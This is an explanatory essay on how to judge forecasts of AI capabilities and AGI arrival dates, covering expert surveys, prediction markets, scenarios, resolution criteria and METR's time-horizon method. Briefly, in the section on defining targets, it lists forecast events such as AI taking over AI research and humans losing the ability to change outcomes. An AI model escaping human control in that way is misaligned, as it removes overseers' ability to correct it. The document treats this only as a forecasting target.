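# How to judge forecasts of AI capabilities and arrival dates

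## What AI forecasts claim and how they can be judged before the outcome

AI forecasting means estimating what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, and when. Academics, AI companies, research institutes and skilled amateurs make these forecasts, and investors, legislators and people working on AI safety act on them. A *timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone. The *target* of a forecast is the event or quantity it is about. The most discussed target is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people can.

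In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the American research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that the AGI dates forecast by surveys, prediction markets and models had all shifted in about five years from the middle of the century towards the near term. They treat this common direction as a fairly robust signal, but predictions of any specific year as a weak one.

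### The main kinds of forecast

In expert surveys, AI researchers give dates or probabilities. The research group AI Impacts has run one series of these surveys since 2016. In the latest round, with answers from December 2024, the 50% date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, as Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reported. When respondents were asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, the date was 2098. Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues (2025) point out in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the report on the 2023 round, that the respondents' expertise is in AI research.

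Crowd forecasts combine the probabilities given by many volunteers on platforms such as Metaculus, and prediction markets similarly combine people's bets. The median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, though Sarma and colleagues warn that the platform's rules for what counts as AGI are easier to meet than many definitions.

Computing-power models estimate how much computation a human-level system would need, often by analogy with the brain, and then project when developers will be able to afford it. The best known is researcher Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" model, which has a median arrival date of around 2050.

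Trend extrapolation fits a curve to past measurements and extends it. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) recounts an early success. In their 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and correctly projected that a program would pass the human champion in 1997. The trend that forecasters now cite most often is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

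Scenarios tell a detailed story of how events might run. The most widely read is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025. In *50* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Lifland explained that the team chose what they thought was the likeliest main course of events, then added details they knew were individually unlikely. Any scenario with many details is unlikely to come true in full. Twenty independent details with an 80% chance each have about a 1% chance of all coming true, so nobody should grade a scenario as if its author had predicted every detail.

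These methods produce different dates. An older review by the research institute Epoch AI, which used a Metaculus figure from October 2022, compared ten forecasts and found median dates from 2039 to after the year 3000. Models based on the details of AI development gave earlier dates than models based on broad historical base rates, and forecasters using their own judgment tended to give even earlier dates.

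### A forecast is a spread of probability over dates

A properly worked-out forecast of when AI will reach a target gives a probability for every date, although newspapers report only a single year. Let *T* be the date on which AI reaches the target. The forecast is the function *F(t)* = P(*T* ≤ *t*), the probability that AI has reached the target by date *t*. The median is the date at which *F* reaches 0.5, and the mode is the most probable single year. An 80% interval runs from the date at which *F* reaches 0.1 to the date at which it reaches 0.9. *F* need not reach 1, because AI may never reach the target. If *F* levels off below 0.5, the forecast has no median.

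Two forecasts can have nearly the same median but differ widely on how late AI might arrive. In Epoch AI's table, Cotra's personal forecast and the Metaculus forecast, both from 2022, have medians of 2040 and 2039. Cotra's forecast reaches 90% probability in 2077, while the Metaculus forecast reaches it in 2193. Someone planning a pension scheme or a treaty would want to know which forecast to believe, and couldn't decide by comparing the medians.

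AI timelines are also lopsided. The forecast AI cannot arrive before today, but delays have no upper limit, so the probability distribution peaks in the near future and has a long tail to the right. The philosopher Toby Ord gives an example in *Broad Timelines* (2026). In early 2026 Kokotajlo, whom the press treats as a leading believer in short timelines, forecast when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord divided the same distribution by American presidential terms and got 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. A planner who prepared only for arrival in 2030 would ignore most of the probability in this forecast.

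Newspapers have misreported a forecast by confusing one summary figure with another. Around the turn of 2026, several reported that Kokotajlo and his co-authors had pushed back their date for AGI. According to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a note from AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, the articles compared an old mode, 2027, with newer medians or with the output of a model run with median inputs. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved later, but by less than reported, from 2028 to the end of 2030. By April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) were moving their forecasts earlier again in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, with Kokotajlo's median for the automation of coding going from late 2029 to mid-2028.

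A forecast's conditions are also part of its claim. A later update in the series, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), gives its dates on the assumption that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A law or a funding crisis that slowed the work would make the real dates later without showing the forecast to be wrong.

### Accuracy and validity

Forecasters of AGI can't yet be judged by their record of predicting it, because AGI will arrive at most once and no forecast of it has come due. By contrast, if a weather forecaster says "70% chance of rain" on a hundred days, anyone can check whether it rained on about seventy of them. By the time anyone has a record on AGI, the decisions that the forecast was meant to inform will already have been made.

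Even the arrival of AGI may be only weak evidence of which forecaster was better. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance by 2030, another gives it 60%, and it arrives in 2029. The second gave the outcome twice the probability, so a reader who had trusted them equally should now put the odds at two to one that the second had the better probabilities. That still leaves a one-in-three chance that the first did.

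Forecasters have track records on related questions, and these provide some evidence. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI progress with what various groups had expected. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, though by less, and the leaders of AI companies somewhat overestimated it. This supports Sarma and colleagues' concern that skill at short, well-specified questions may not carry over to a different kind of question. It also illustrates the timing problem, since Todd could make the comparison only in October 2026.

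A forecast's *accuracy* is how closely it matches what happened, which nobody can know until afterwards. Its *validity* is how well the reasons and evidence behind it support its claim, which a reader can examine on the day of publication. A forecast can have one without the other. Someone who picks a year out of a hat may turn out to be right, and events that a careful forecaster gives a 20% chance will still happen one time in five. Validity is a reason to give a forecast weight, and for a one-off event readers have little else to judge it by.

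### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions

Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012) was effectively the first systematic assessment of AI timelines. It used a database of 257 published predictions about AI, going back to the 1950s, that two researchers had collected. Ninety-five of them gave a date for AI of roughly human ability, and Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year. He used the midpoint when the predictor gave a range, the year by which AI had a 50% chance of arriving when the predictor gave one, and the median expert's estimate when a source pooled several opinions.

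The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between experts were common. Of the 62 predictions that the paper counted as expert, however, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 others. Fifteen predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert ones, and current predictions from failed ones. They also rejected the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive around the end of their own lives, because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's life expectancy.

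Their explanation, drawn from psychology, was that experts tend to do well at repetitive tasks with quick feedback and badly at unique tasks without feedback. Predicting when AI will arrive is a very clear example of the second kind.

The most famous of these findings was a mistake. Katja Grace of AI Impacts pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) that the published spreadsheet has no column for whether a predictor was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala seem to have used a column that recorded how each person had reached the prediction, with "expert authority" as one of eight options. Several people, including Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made this error. Ten years later, Sarma and colleagues quote the finding without the correction.

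Sorting the predictions more carefully does reveal differences between groups. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version of the data, cuts the 95 entries to 65 by removing duplicates, survey summaries and some entries collected in a biased way. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for people working specifically on AGI and 2051 for other AI researchers. The groups are small (13 and 16 people), and AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* notes that the 18-year gap may exist because those closest to the work know more or because optimists are more likely to choose it. Volunteered public statements also gave dates about a decade earlier than surveys of similar people, as we would expect if people with exciting views speak up more.

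The comparison with failed predictions is also weak because a prediction could count as failed by 2012 only if its date had already passed, which excluded most long-range predictions. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* adds that the paper compared the failures with all predictions, rather than old predictions with new ones. Converting a prediction's wording into a single year also takes some guesswork. Under Armstrong's midpoint rule, "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could be dated fifty years apart, though the speakers probably meant nearly the same thing.

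The wide disagreement, a weaker version of the cluster, and the argument about feedback still hold. When Armstrong redid the count with four proper groups, 36% of all predictions were for dates 10 to 25 years ahead. The share ranged from 54% among AGI researchers to 13% among people outside AI and futurism.

### A field without means of validation

Feedback on AI forecasts has been slow to come. In 2020 Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked a panel of fifteen experts what research on AI forecasting should tackle first, and twelve of them scored the resulting list. One of their highest priorities was how to validate forecasts that have not yet fully resolved.

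Sarma and colleagues found that problem still open in 2026. They argue that the field lacks nearly everything needed to check its forecasts: resolved forecasts, benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for scoring AI systems) that stay informative as systems improve, and independent tests of the forecasting models that shape opinion. Weather forecasting and macroeconomics have rival research groups and decades of correction behind them, whereas AGI forecasting, they say, is more like early climate projection, with high stakes and few events to learn from. A single team typically builds an influential model. Outsiders may criticise its assumptions, but they have not systematically rerun it, checked its code for errors or tried other inputs.

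The diagnosis is persuasive, though it rests on a reading of the literature rather than on new measurements. The authors say that their review was not systematic and that language models drafted most of its prose, which the researchers then checked. Some forecasters have begun to do part of what the review recommends. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* compared *AI 2027* with actual events and estimated that they had moved at 70 to 90% of the pace in the story. Although this is a self-assessment that outsiders would need to repeat, it does check a forecast against outcomes.

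### Four criteria

Readers can examine a forecast before its outcome is known using four criteria, all taken from fields where people have studied the problem for longer.

*Clarity* comes first, because nobody can weigh evidence for a claim without knowing what the claim is. A forecast is clear if people who disagree about AI would still agree on whether the predicted event had happened. Professional forecast scorers insist on written rules for deciding this, known as resolution criteria, and measurement theory likewise requires a quantity to be defined before anyone tries to measure it. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual survey from the investor Nathan Benaich, fails this test. Its last prediction is "AGI 2027", and Lee (2026) complains in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the report gives no definition for scoring it.

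*Fit with the evidence* means that the data measure what the forecast is about and that the conclusion follows from them. The first condition is construct validity, a term from psychological testing for whether a score reflects the ability it is supposed to measure. The second draws more on the validation of simulation models, in which people vary the inputs and see whether the result holds up. A standard failure, which Armstrong and Sotala call "Moore's law hence AI", is to work out when computers will match the brain's processing power and predict AI for that year. The argument holds only if AI needs no new ideas, just more work of a known kind. Otherwise, the date is guesswork. Armstrong and Sotala compared this problem to the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved, for which mathematicians seldom tried to predict the year of a proof.

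*Adaptability* is whether a forecast still applies when the leading companies, training methods or system designs change, and whether its author will notice if it doesn't. Modellers in other fields retest a simulation when the system it represents changes. Armstrong and Sotala proposed a related exercise, which is to imagine that history had gone slightly differently in some respect the model ignores and ask whether the model would still have held. They judged that Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, needed little more than a market economy and the absence of major catastrophes. A forecast would fail on adaptability if, for example, its author kept assuming that time horizons double every seven months, the average for 2019 to 2025, after the doubling time had dropped to four. Over two years, doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by 11, while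 doubling every four months multiplies it by 64.

*Responsibility* concerns the people who make a forecast and those who use it. Judging it involves asking who made the forecast, what they stand to gain, whether they have stated their uncertainty, and what readers will do with it. Doctors, engineers and government scientists have long faced such questions about the ethics of expert advice. The questions matter more for AI forecasts because of reflexivity, the effect of a published forecast on the thing it forecasts. Predicting an early arrival can attract money and talent that make AI arrive sooner. An AI company fails this test if it announces that AGI is two years off, raises capital on the strength of the announcement, and then offers the size of the investment as proof that the date is sound.

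## Defining the target: what exactly is predicted

One way to test whether a forecast is clear is to imagine that its deadline has passed. Suppose the forecast is "AGI by 2030", and at the end of 2030 an AI system can do the work of any accountant, lawyer or software engineer, but no robot can rewire a house. Or suppose the system exists only inside the company that built it and costs more per hour than the people it would replace. Or suppose it does excellent work nine times out of ten, but the tenth time makes a mistake that would get an employee sacked. If two careful readers would disagree about whether the forecast came true in such cases, it is unclear.

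Planners need to know exactly what a forecast predicts as much as the people scoring it do. Sarma and colleagues cite wargames from 2024 in which participants' policy recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much warning they expected.

### What a target has to specify

Definitions of human-level AI differ mainly in which tasks they cover and whom they compare the machine with. Here are six in common use.

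| Term | What the AI must do | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (Grace and colleagues) | Every task | Human workers, whom machines must beat on both quality and cost |
| Human-level machine intelligence (2019 survey of machine-learning researchers) | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks | The median person paid to do the task in 2019 |
| High-level machine intelligence (Müller and Bostrom) | Most human professions | A typical human |
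| AGI (OpenAI's charter) | Most economically valuable work | Human level |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (Kokotajlo and colleagues) | Virtually all cognitive tasks | The best human professionals |
| Transformative AI | Cause a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution | None |

The 2019 wording in *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (2022) settles two points that the others mostly leave open. It requires machines to do the tasks "collectively", so either a thousand specialised programs or one general system would count. It also fixes the year of the human standard, which would otherwise rise as AI tools improve the median professional's work.

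A forecast needs separate conditions for reliability and cost. Without them, a demonstration that worked once and cost a million dollars would count as achieving the capability. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) told respondents in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* to treat a capability as achieved only if an AI system could do the job as cheaply and reliably as people do now.

Forecasters also mean different stages of the same development. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from when it is built into widely used products and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or security. The gaps can be long. American factories took two to four decades after first adopting electricity to show productivity gains across the sector. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months.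 A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

An even earlier stage is feasibility, which a task can reach before anyone has built a system to do it. When Katja Grace and her colleagues asked AI researchers when various tasks would be "feasible", they meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do the task within a year if it chose to.

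Dates at the other end of the scale concern control over events more than ability. In November 2026 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, listed events that people may mean when they talk about timelines. They include the point at which AI has taken over AI research, the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and human extinction.

A forecast should also have written resolution criteria that name the event, the threshold, the deadline and the source or judge that will determine whether the event happened. They should also specify how to settle the question if that source disappears. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a white paper from the Forecasting Research Institute, such criteria keep forecasters from reading the same question in different ways and make it possible to check accuracy afterwards. The first reason applies even if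 nobody will score the forecast.

Finally, a target should include any conditions the forecast assumes, such as the AI Futures Project's assumption of no substantial deliberate slowdown. A reader who wants the overall probability has to allow for the chance that the condition fails. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance by 2030 if nobody deliberately slows AI development and a 10% chance if somebody does, and thinks it 75% likely that nobody will. The overall probability is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 10% = 47.5%, so a newspaper that reports the 60% without its condition misstates the forecast.

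### The same researchers, 2047 and 2116

In October 2023, Grace and her colleagues asked AI researchers two questions that seem to mean nearly the same thing, but the combined answers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, were 69 years apart. The first question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the 1,714 answers combined to give a 50% chance by 2047. The second was when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and the 774 answers combined to give a 50% chance by 2116.

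Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. To get each date, the researchers fitted a curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and took the date at which the average reached 50%. Neither date is therefore the median respondent's answer, although people often call these dates medians.

The dates are also in a strange order. Occupations consist largely of tasks, so at any given date the probability that machines can do every occupation should be at least as high as the probability that they can do every task. Yet the same 2023 survey gave tasks an even chance by 2047, and gave occupations a 10% chance by 2037 and an even chance only in the next century. The gap between the even-chance dates was also more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022.

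Both questions told people to think about feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. But only the question about tasks asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who got the question about occupations had first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named an occupation that they thought would be among the last to go. The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* suggests that respondents may also have pictured physical work when thinking about occupations but not tasks, or may have read adoption into the question despite the instruction.

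Grace and her colleagues say they don't know which explanation is right. The missing assumption about science seems too weak to explain the 69-year difference alone, since respondents would have to expect a very serious disruption. The run of examples is a more plausible explanation, because people can easily say "every task" without imagining any, but an example such as a surgeon is harder to ignore. This is a guess, though, and an experiment that varied one difference at a time would be better evidence.

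Another survey result suggests that the earlier date is closer to how researchers see their own work. The team asked respondents what fraction of the way to human-level performance their own area had come since they joined it. Extrapolating those answers at a constant rate gave a median of 19 more years. That is much closer to the 24 years for all tasks than to the 93 years for all occupations, although it covers only the respondents' own specialities.

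The form of the question changes the forecasts even when the definition stays the same. Half the respondents were given fixed probabilities and supplied the years ("when will there be a 50% chance?"), while the other half were given fixed years and supplied the probabilities ("how likely is it within 20 years?"). For machines doing every task, people given probabilities put the 50% point 17 years away, and people given years put it 34 years away. Sarma and colleagues put framing effects within one definition at 10 to 15 years, but here the gap is 17. Nobody knows which form gives better forecasts, so the survey's combined forecast gives them equal weight, and its 2047 date is a compromise between roughly 2040 and 2057.

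The dates themselves, such as 2047 for when experts expect human-level AI, are the weakest part of the survey. Comparisons over time are more reliable. The survey used the same mix of question forms in 2022 and 2023, so framing can't easily explain why the date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier.

Definitions also get mixed up when people cite surveys. Sarma and colleagues describe the 2116 estimate as requiring economic deployment, which the question explicitly told respondents to ignore. Elsewhere, they report the 69-year gap but replace "every task" with Müller and Bostrom's much easier definition, most professions at the level of a typical human. Their review is generally careful about definitions, so these slips are a good reason to check the original question before using any survey number.

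### Predicting what other people will say

The Forecasting Research Institute had a different problem with the wording of a question it had designed to be scorable. The Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys more than 300 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. In the first wave, in 2025, the Institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks.

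In 2030 people may well disagree about which scenario came closest, so the Institute planned to ask the panel to decide. In 2025 it asked respondents to predict what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose rapid progress.

The white paper originally reported this as a 23% *chance* that the state of AI would most closely match the rapid scenario. A footnote described the question a third way, as the probability that panelists would choose each scenario. A predicted share of votes differs from a probability. For example, a candidate whom forecasters expect to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning.

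A respondent's probability that progress will be rapid can differ widely from the share of the panel they should expect to say "rapid". Let *p* be that probability, *a* the share that would say "rapid" if progress were rapid, and *b* the share that would say so if it weren't. The respondent should expect a share of *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*. Someone with *p* = 10%, *a* = 95% and *b* = 15% should answer 23%. So should someone with *p* = 25%, *a* = 80% and *b* = 4%, who thinks rapid progress two and a half times as likely. Even a respondent who is certain that progress won't be rapid should answer 23% if they expect 23% of the panel to say "rapid" anyway.

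Readers noticed the mismatch, and the Institute corrected the white paper. The corrected finding is that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say that the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. This describes the question accurately, but at least one superforecaster on the panel said he had answered as if the question asked for the probability of rapid progress, and nobody knows how many others did the same. The description of the three scenarios ran to several pages, which made the unusual question easy to forget.

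The Institute replied that each of its five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence. That is fair, and this was only one of 18 questions. The Institute also had a reason to ask about the panel, because predictions of its votes can be scored, unlike predictions of which scenario "really" happened. But the survey could ask both questions. Respondents could first give their own probability of rapid progress, and then predict how the panel will vote.

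In the later survey by Karger and colleagues, respondents gave the probability that each scenario would be the panel's most common choice. This is closer to a direct forecast, because it is less likely that the panel as a whole will choose the wrong scenario than that many of its members will. The paper describes the answers as each respondent's probability that the world will end up in each scenario, which is still not quite what respondents were asked.

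Respondents must pick which of three scenarios reality matches "most closely," so the rapid scenario can be the best match even if much of it hasn't happened. A high probability for "closest to rapid" therefore doesn't mean a high probability of AI writing prize-winning novels.

### Uneven abilities

A more basic objection is that general AI has no threshold to forecast. AI systems can be far better than people at some tasks and worse at others that look easier, a pattern that researchers call jaggedness. If this continues, AI will pass people at different tasks in different years, with no single year in which it reaches human level, and anyone who announces the arrival of AGI will be choosing a point along the way. Sarma and colleagues add that AI may become dangerous in a field such as cybersecurity or biology before it counts as general by any definition. Several AI companies accordingly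 tie their safety measures to specific dangerous capabilities rather than to AGI.

The objection works well against a loose use of the term, but "all tasks" can still have a clear meaning. Let *T*₁, *T*₂ and so on be the dates at which machines become able to do each task on an agreed list. The date for all of them is the latest one, max(*T*₁, *T*₂, …). That date is well defined, however jagged progress is, if machines ever become able to do every task on the list.

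Readers can check whether forecasts are consistent, because the chance that AI can do every task by a certain date can't be higher than the chance that it can do the hardest one by then. The researchers surveyed in 2023 seem to have broken this rule. They gave AI an even chance of solving long-standing mathematical problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years, but an even chance of doing every task within only 24. One could answer that such problems don't belong among the tasks because no human worker solves them on demand, but the survey didn't list which tasks "every task" covers.

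The main drawback of an "all tasks" target is that progress towards it is hard to interpret. If AI can do 95% of the list, the date still depends entirely on the remaining 5%, which may take a year or thirty. Scores that average over many abilities have the same problem. Sarma and colleagues describe a scheme by Dan Hendrycks and others that compares AI with a well-educated adult in ten areas of cognition. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with a serious weakness in long-term memory. The score doesn't measure how long the memory problem will take to solve, so it doesn't show that AI had covered 57% of the distance in time.

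An imprecise threshold can still be useful for planning. Mowshowitz argues this about recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. He says there will be no exact minute at which it starts, but it still helps to talk about a point at which it has clearly begun and people are increasingly out of the loop. That seems right for deciding what to prepare for, but scoring a forecast requires someone to choose an exact threshold. Forecasters can make that choice less arbitrary by giving dates for several separate abilities as well as for the whole list.

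### Easy to resolve or worth knowing

The targets that are easiest to check are often poor stand-ins for what people want to know. Some definitions use a threshold of training computation, which regulators may find convenient to administer. But the same amount of computation can produce systems of different ability, and a company can stay just under the threshold.

A benchmark score is closer to ability and nearly as easy to look up. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert on the LEAP panel predicted that the best AI system would score 14% in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems. The Institute chose this benchmark because skill at hard coding is some evidence that AI might soon contribute to its own development. Anyone can resolve the question, but it is interesting only because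 of that possible link, and a forecast's reader still has to check separately whether the score measures the ability that matters.

Official-looking statistics can mislead in the same way. The LEAP panel's median forecast for global private AI investment in 2030 was $260 billion, twice the 2024 figure. The question resolves using an Our World in Data series that may leave out data centres, companies' internal research and spending by publicly traded firms. Although the question is clear, an investor who took $260 billion as a forecast of total world spending on AI would be badly misinformed.

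Resolving questions about more important events takes more judgment. LEAP also asked whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize problem. That would matter much more than a benchmark score, but someone has to decide what "substantially" means. Whether AI has transformed society as much as the industrial revolution did is about as important as a question can be, but historians might argue over the answer for decades.

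Sarma and colleagues attribute the easier definitions of AGI on forecasting platforms to the need for verifiable targets, which tend to be narrower and so easier to reach. Part of the gap between early dates on platforms and later dates in surveys may therefore reflect these definitions rather than disagreement about how fast AI is moving.

A forecast needs both broad and narrow questions. Having a named panel judge the broad ones under written rules seems the best compromise, and a few narrow ones would show sooner whether the forecaster is on track.

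### Rewriting "AGI by 2030"

If someone forecasts "AGI by 2030" and agrees to make it resolvable, the first thing to settle is the deadline, because "by 2030" could mean before the year starts or before it ends. Choosing 31 December 2030 is easy and removes a year of ambiguity.

The next choice is the range of work. Including physical work keeps the forecast close to what many people mean by "general", but then a shortage of good robots could decide the result. Limiting the forecast to paid work that people do entirely on a computer makes testing practical, but it leaves out surgery, plumbing and most of farming. It also makes an early date more likely because, as a general rule, removing tasks or other requirements can only raise the probability of success.

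A panel can't test every computer task, so it draws 200 at random from a public list of occupations and sets the pass mark at 90%. Drawing the tasks late and at random stops developers from preparing for particular ones. The 90% mark keeps a few odd failures from deciding the result, but the tasks a system fails might include ones that research or management depends on. Sampling also adds noise, so a system that could do exactly 90% of such tasks would usually score between 86% and 94% on a sample of 200.

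The forecaster uses the median professional paid to do the task in 2025 as the human standard. A comparison with the best experts would be better evidence of whether AI can advance science, but the best experts are harder to identify and hire. Graders compare the work without knowing who produced it. If the AI matches a median professional, they should judge its work at least as good in half or more of the comparisons. Because this condition doesn't measure how bad the AI's work is in the other comparisons, the forecaster adds a reliability condition that clients must reject the AI's work as unusable no more often than the professionals'. The AI must also cost no more than the professional's pay.

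The forecaster must then decide whether one system has to meet the target alone or whether many can meet it together. Requiring a single system preserves the "general" in AGI, but excludes a collection of specialised programs that could have the same effect on the economy.

The panel also needs access to the system. This rules out announcements that nobody can check, but the question will resolve "no" if a company keeps a sufficiently capable system secret. The forecaster could instead accept a company's word, which would catch secret systems but would require trusting an interested party.

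The last choice is whether to assume that nobody slows AI development down. Leaving the assumption out gives planners the overall probability, while a separate question about a slowdown lets readers see how much of the doubt is political. The result might read:

> By 31 December 2030, will an independent panel find that a single AI system can do at least 90% of 200 tasks, drawn at random from paid work that people do entirely on a computer? A task counts if blind graders judge the system's work at least as good as that of the median professional of 2025 in at least half of the comparisons, and the work costs no more than the professional's. Across all tasks, clients must not reject the system's work more often than the professionals'. If no panel has run the test by the deadline, the question is void.

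The void clause keeps a lack of funding for the test from counting as evidence about AI, but it also leaves the forecaster without a score if nobody pays for the test. The question still omits effects on the wider economy and large projects that take months, which graders can't wait for. A companion question can cover some of that. LEAP has one on the share of American working hours assisted by generative AI. The median expert forecast was 18% in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024.

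## Checking what the numbers behind a forecast measure

A forecast with perfect resolution rules can still mislead if the number behind it measures something other than the ability its readers care about. To check this, a reader has to trace the number back to the tasks, the people who timed and marked them, and the formula that combined the results. Doing so matters most for the time horizon because so many forecasts rely on it. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, introduced the measure in March 2025, and both campaigners for a slowdown in AI development and believers in AI's future profits have since used it readily.

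### How METR computes a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks. The version it used for most of 2026 had 228 tasks, nearly all of them software work. They range from looking up a fact to training a small AI model. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that marks the result as a success or a failure.

METR then times software engineers, who usually make about four attempts at each task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times (for *n* times, the *n*th root of their product). If three engineers finish in one, two and four hours and a fourth gives up, the task's human time is two hours. When a task has too few successes, or nobody to time, METR uses an expert's estimate instead. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, put the share of tasks with such estimates at 29%.

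Next, each AI system attempts each task several times without help. METR counts the successes and ignores how long the system takes. A two-hour horizon therefore means that the system has an even chance of completing tasks that take people two hours, not that it can work for two hours.

To find that point, METR fits a logistic curve to each system's results:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* log₂(*t*)

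Here *p* is the system's chance of success at a task that takes a human *t* minutes, and *p*/(1 − *p*) is the odds of success. A higher *a* means a more capable system, and a higher *b* means that the chance of success falls faster as tasks get longer. At *p* = 0.5 the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0, so log₂(*t*) = *a*/*b*, and the time horizon is 2^(*a*/*b*) minutes.

Suppose a system has *a* = 4.2 and *b* = 0.7. Then *a*/*b* = 6, and the horizon is 2⁶ = 64 minutes. Each doubling of task length lowers the logarithm of the odds by 0.7, which roughly halves the odds.

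| Human time | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 16 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 64 minutes | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours 16 minutes | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 17 hours 4 minutes | 1 to 16 | 6% |

The same system therefore has a 50% horizon of about an hour and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. If a forecast gives a time horizon without its percentage, readers could misjudge it by a factor of four in this case, and by more when *b* is smaller.

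A system with a 50% time horizon of one hour can do some one-hour tasks almost every time and others almost never, rather than having an even chance on each. Nguyen and Fithian looked at how often a system's repeated runs at one task all ended the same way. If the runs were independent, the fitted curve would make about 60% of these sets unanimous, but 83% of them were. Readers therefore can't tell which tasks a system will do reliably just from how long they take a human.

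### What a tenfold jump means

METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time the task takes a human, *t*. Going from 3 minutes to 30 should be as big a step as going from 30 minutes to five hours. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced log₂(*t*) in the formula with a flexible curve *f*(log₂ *t*) that can bend but never fall. In the fuller of their two models, they also used the results of all the systems that tried a task to estimate how hard it is for AI. This method, item-response theory, comes from educational testing, where it separates a student's ability from a question's difficulty.

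The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. So on average, a task that takes a person 25 minutes is barely harder for AI than one that takes 3.

In an invented example, three-minute tasks have a difficulty of 4.0, thirty-minute tasks 4.5 and five-hour tasks 8.0. A system whose ability rose from 4.0 to 4.5 would get a horizon ten times as long. For the next tenfold increase, its ability would have to rise by 3.5, seven times as much. Nguyen and Fithian don't give the real ratio in this form, but they conclude that the jump from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to five hours.

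They have good evidence for the bend. They hid about a fifth of the task families at a time, fitted each model to the rest and graded its predictions for the hidden tasks using proper scoring rules, under which a forecaster does best by stating their true belief. Both of their models scored better than the straight-line version on all twelve measures. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4. The three curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems, so the correction matters more for the earlier points on METR's graph than for the latest ones.

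Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each system's estimated ability, rescaled, instead of its horizon, and almost exactly reproduced METR's published graph. This supports reading the graph as a record of progress in software work, but weakens the case for reading its values as minutes. They don't dispute the exponential growth, which can't be an artefact of the fitting because the formula doesn't use release dates.

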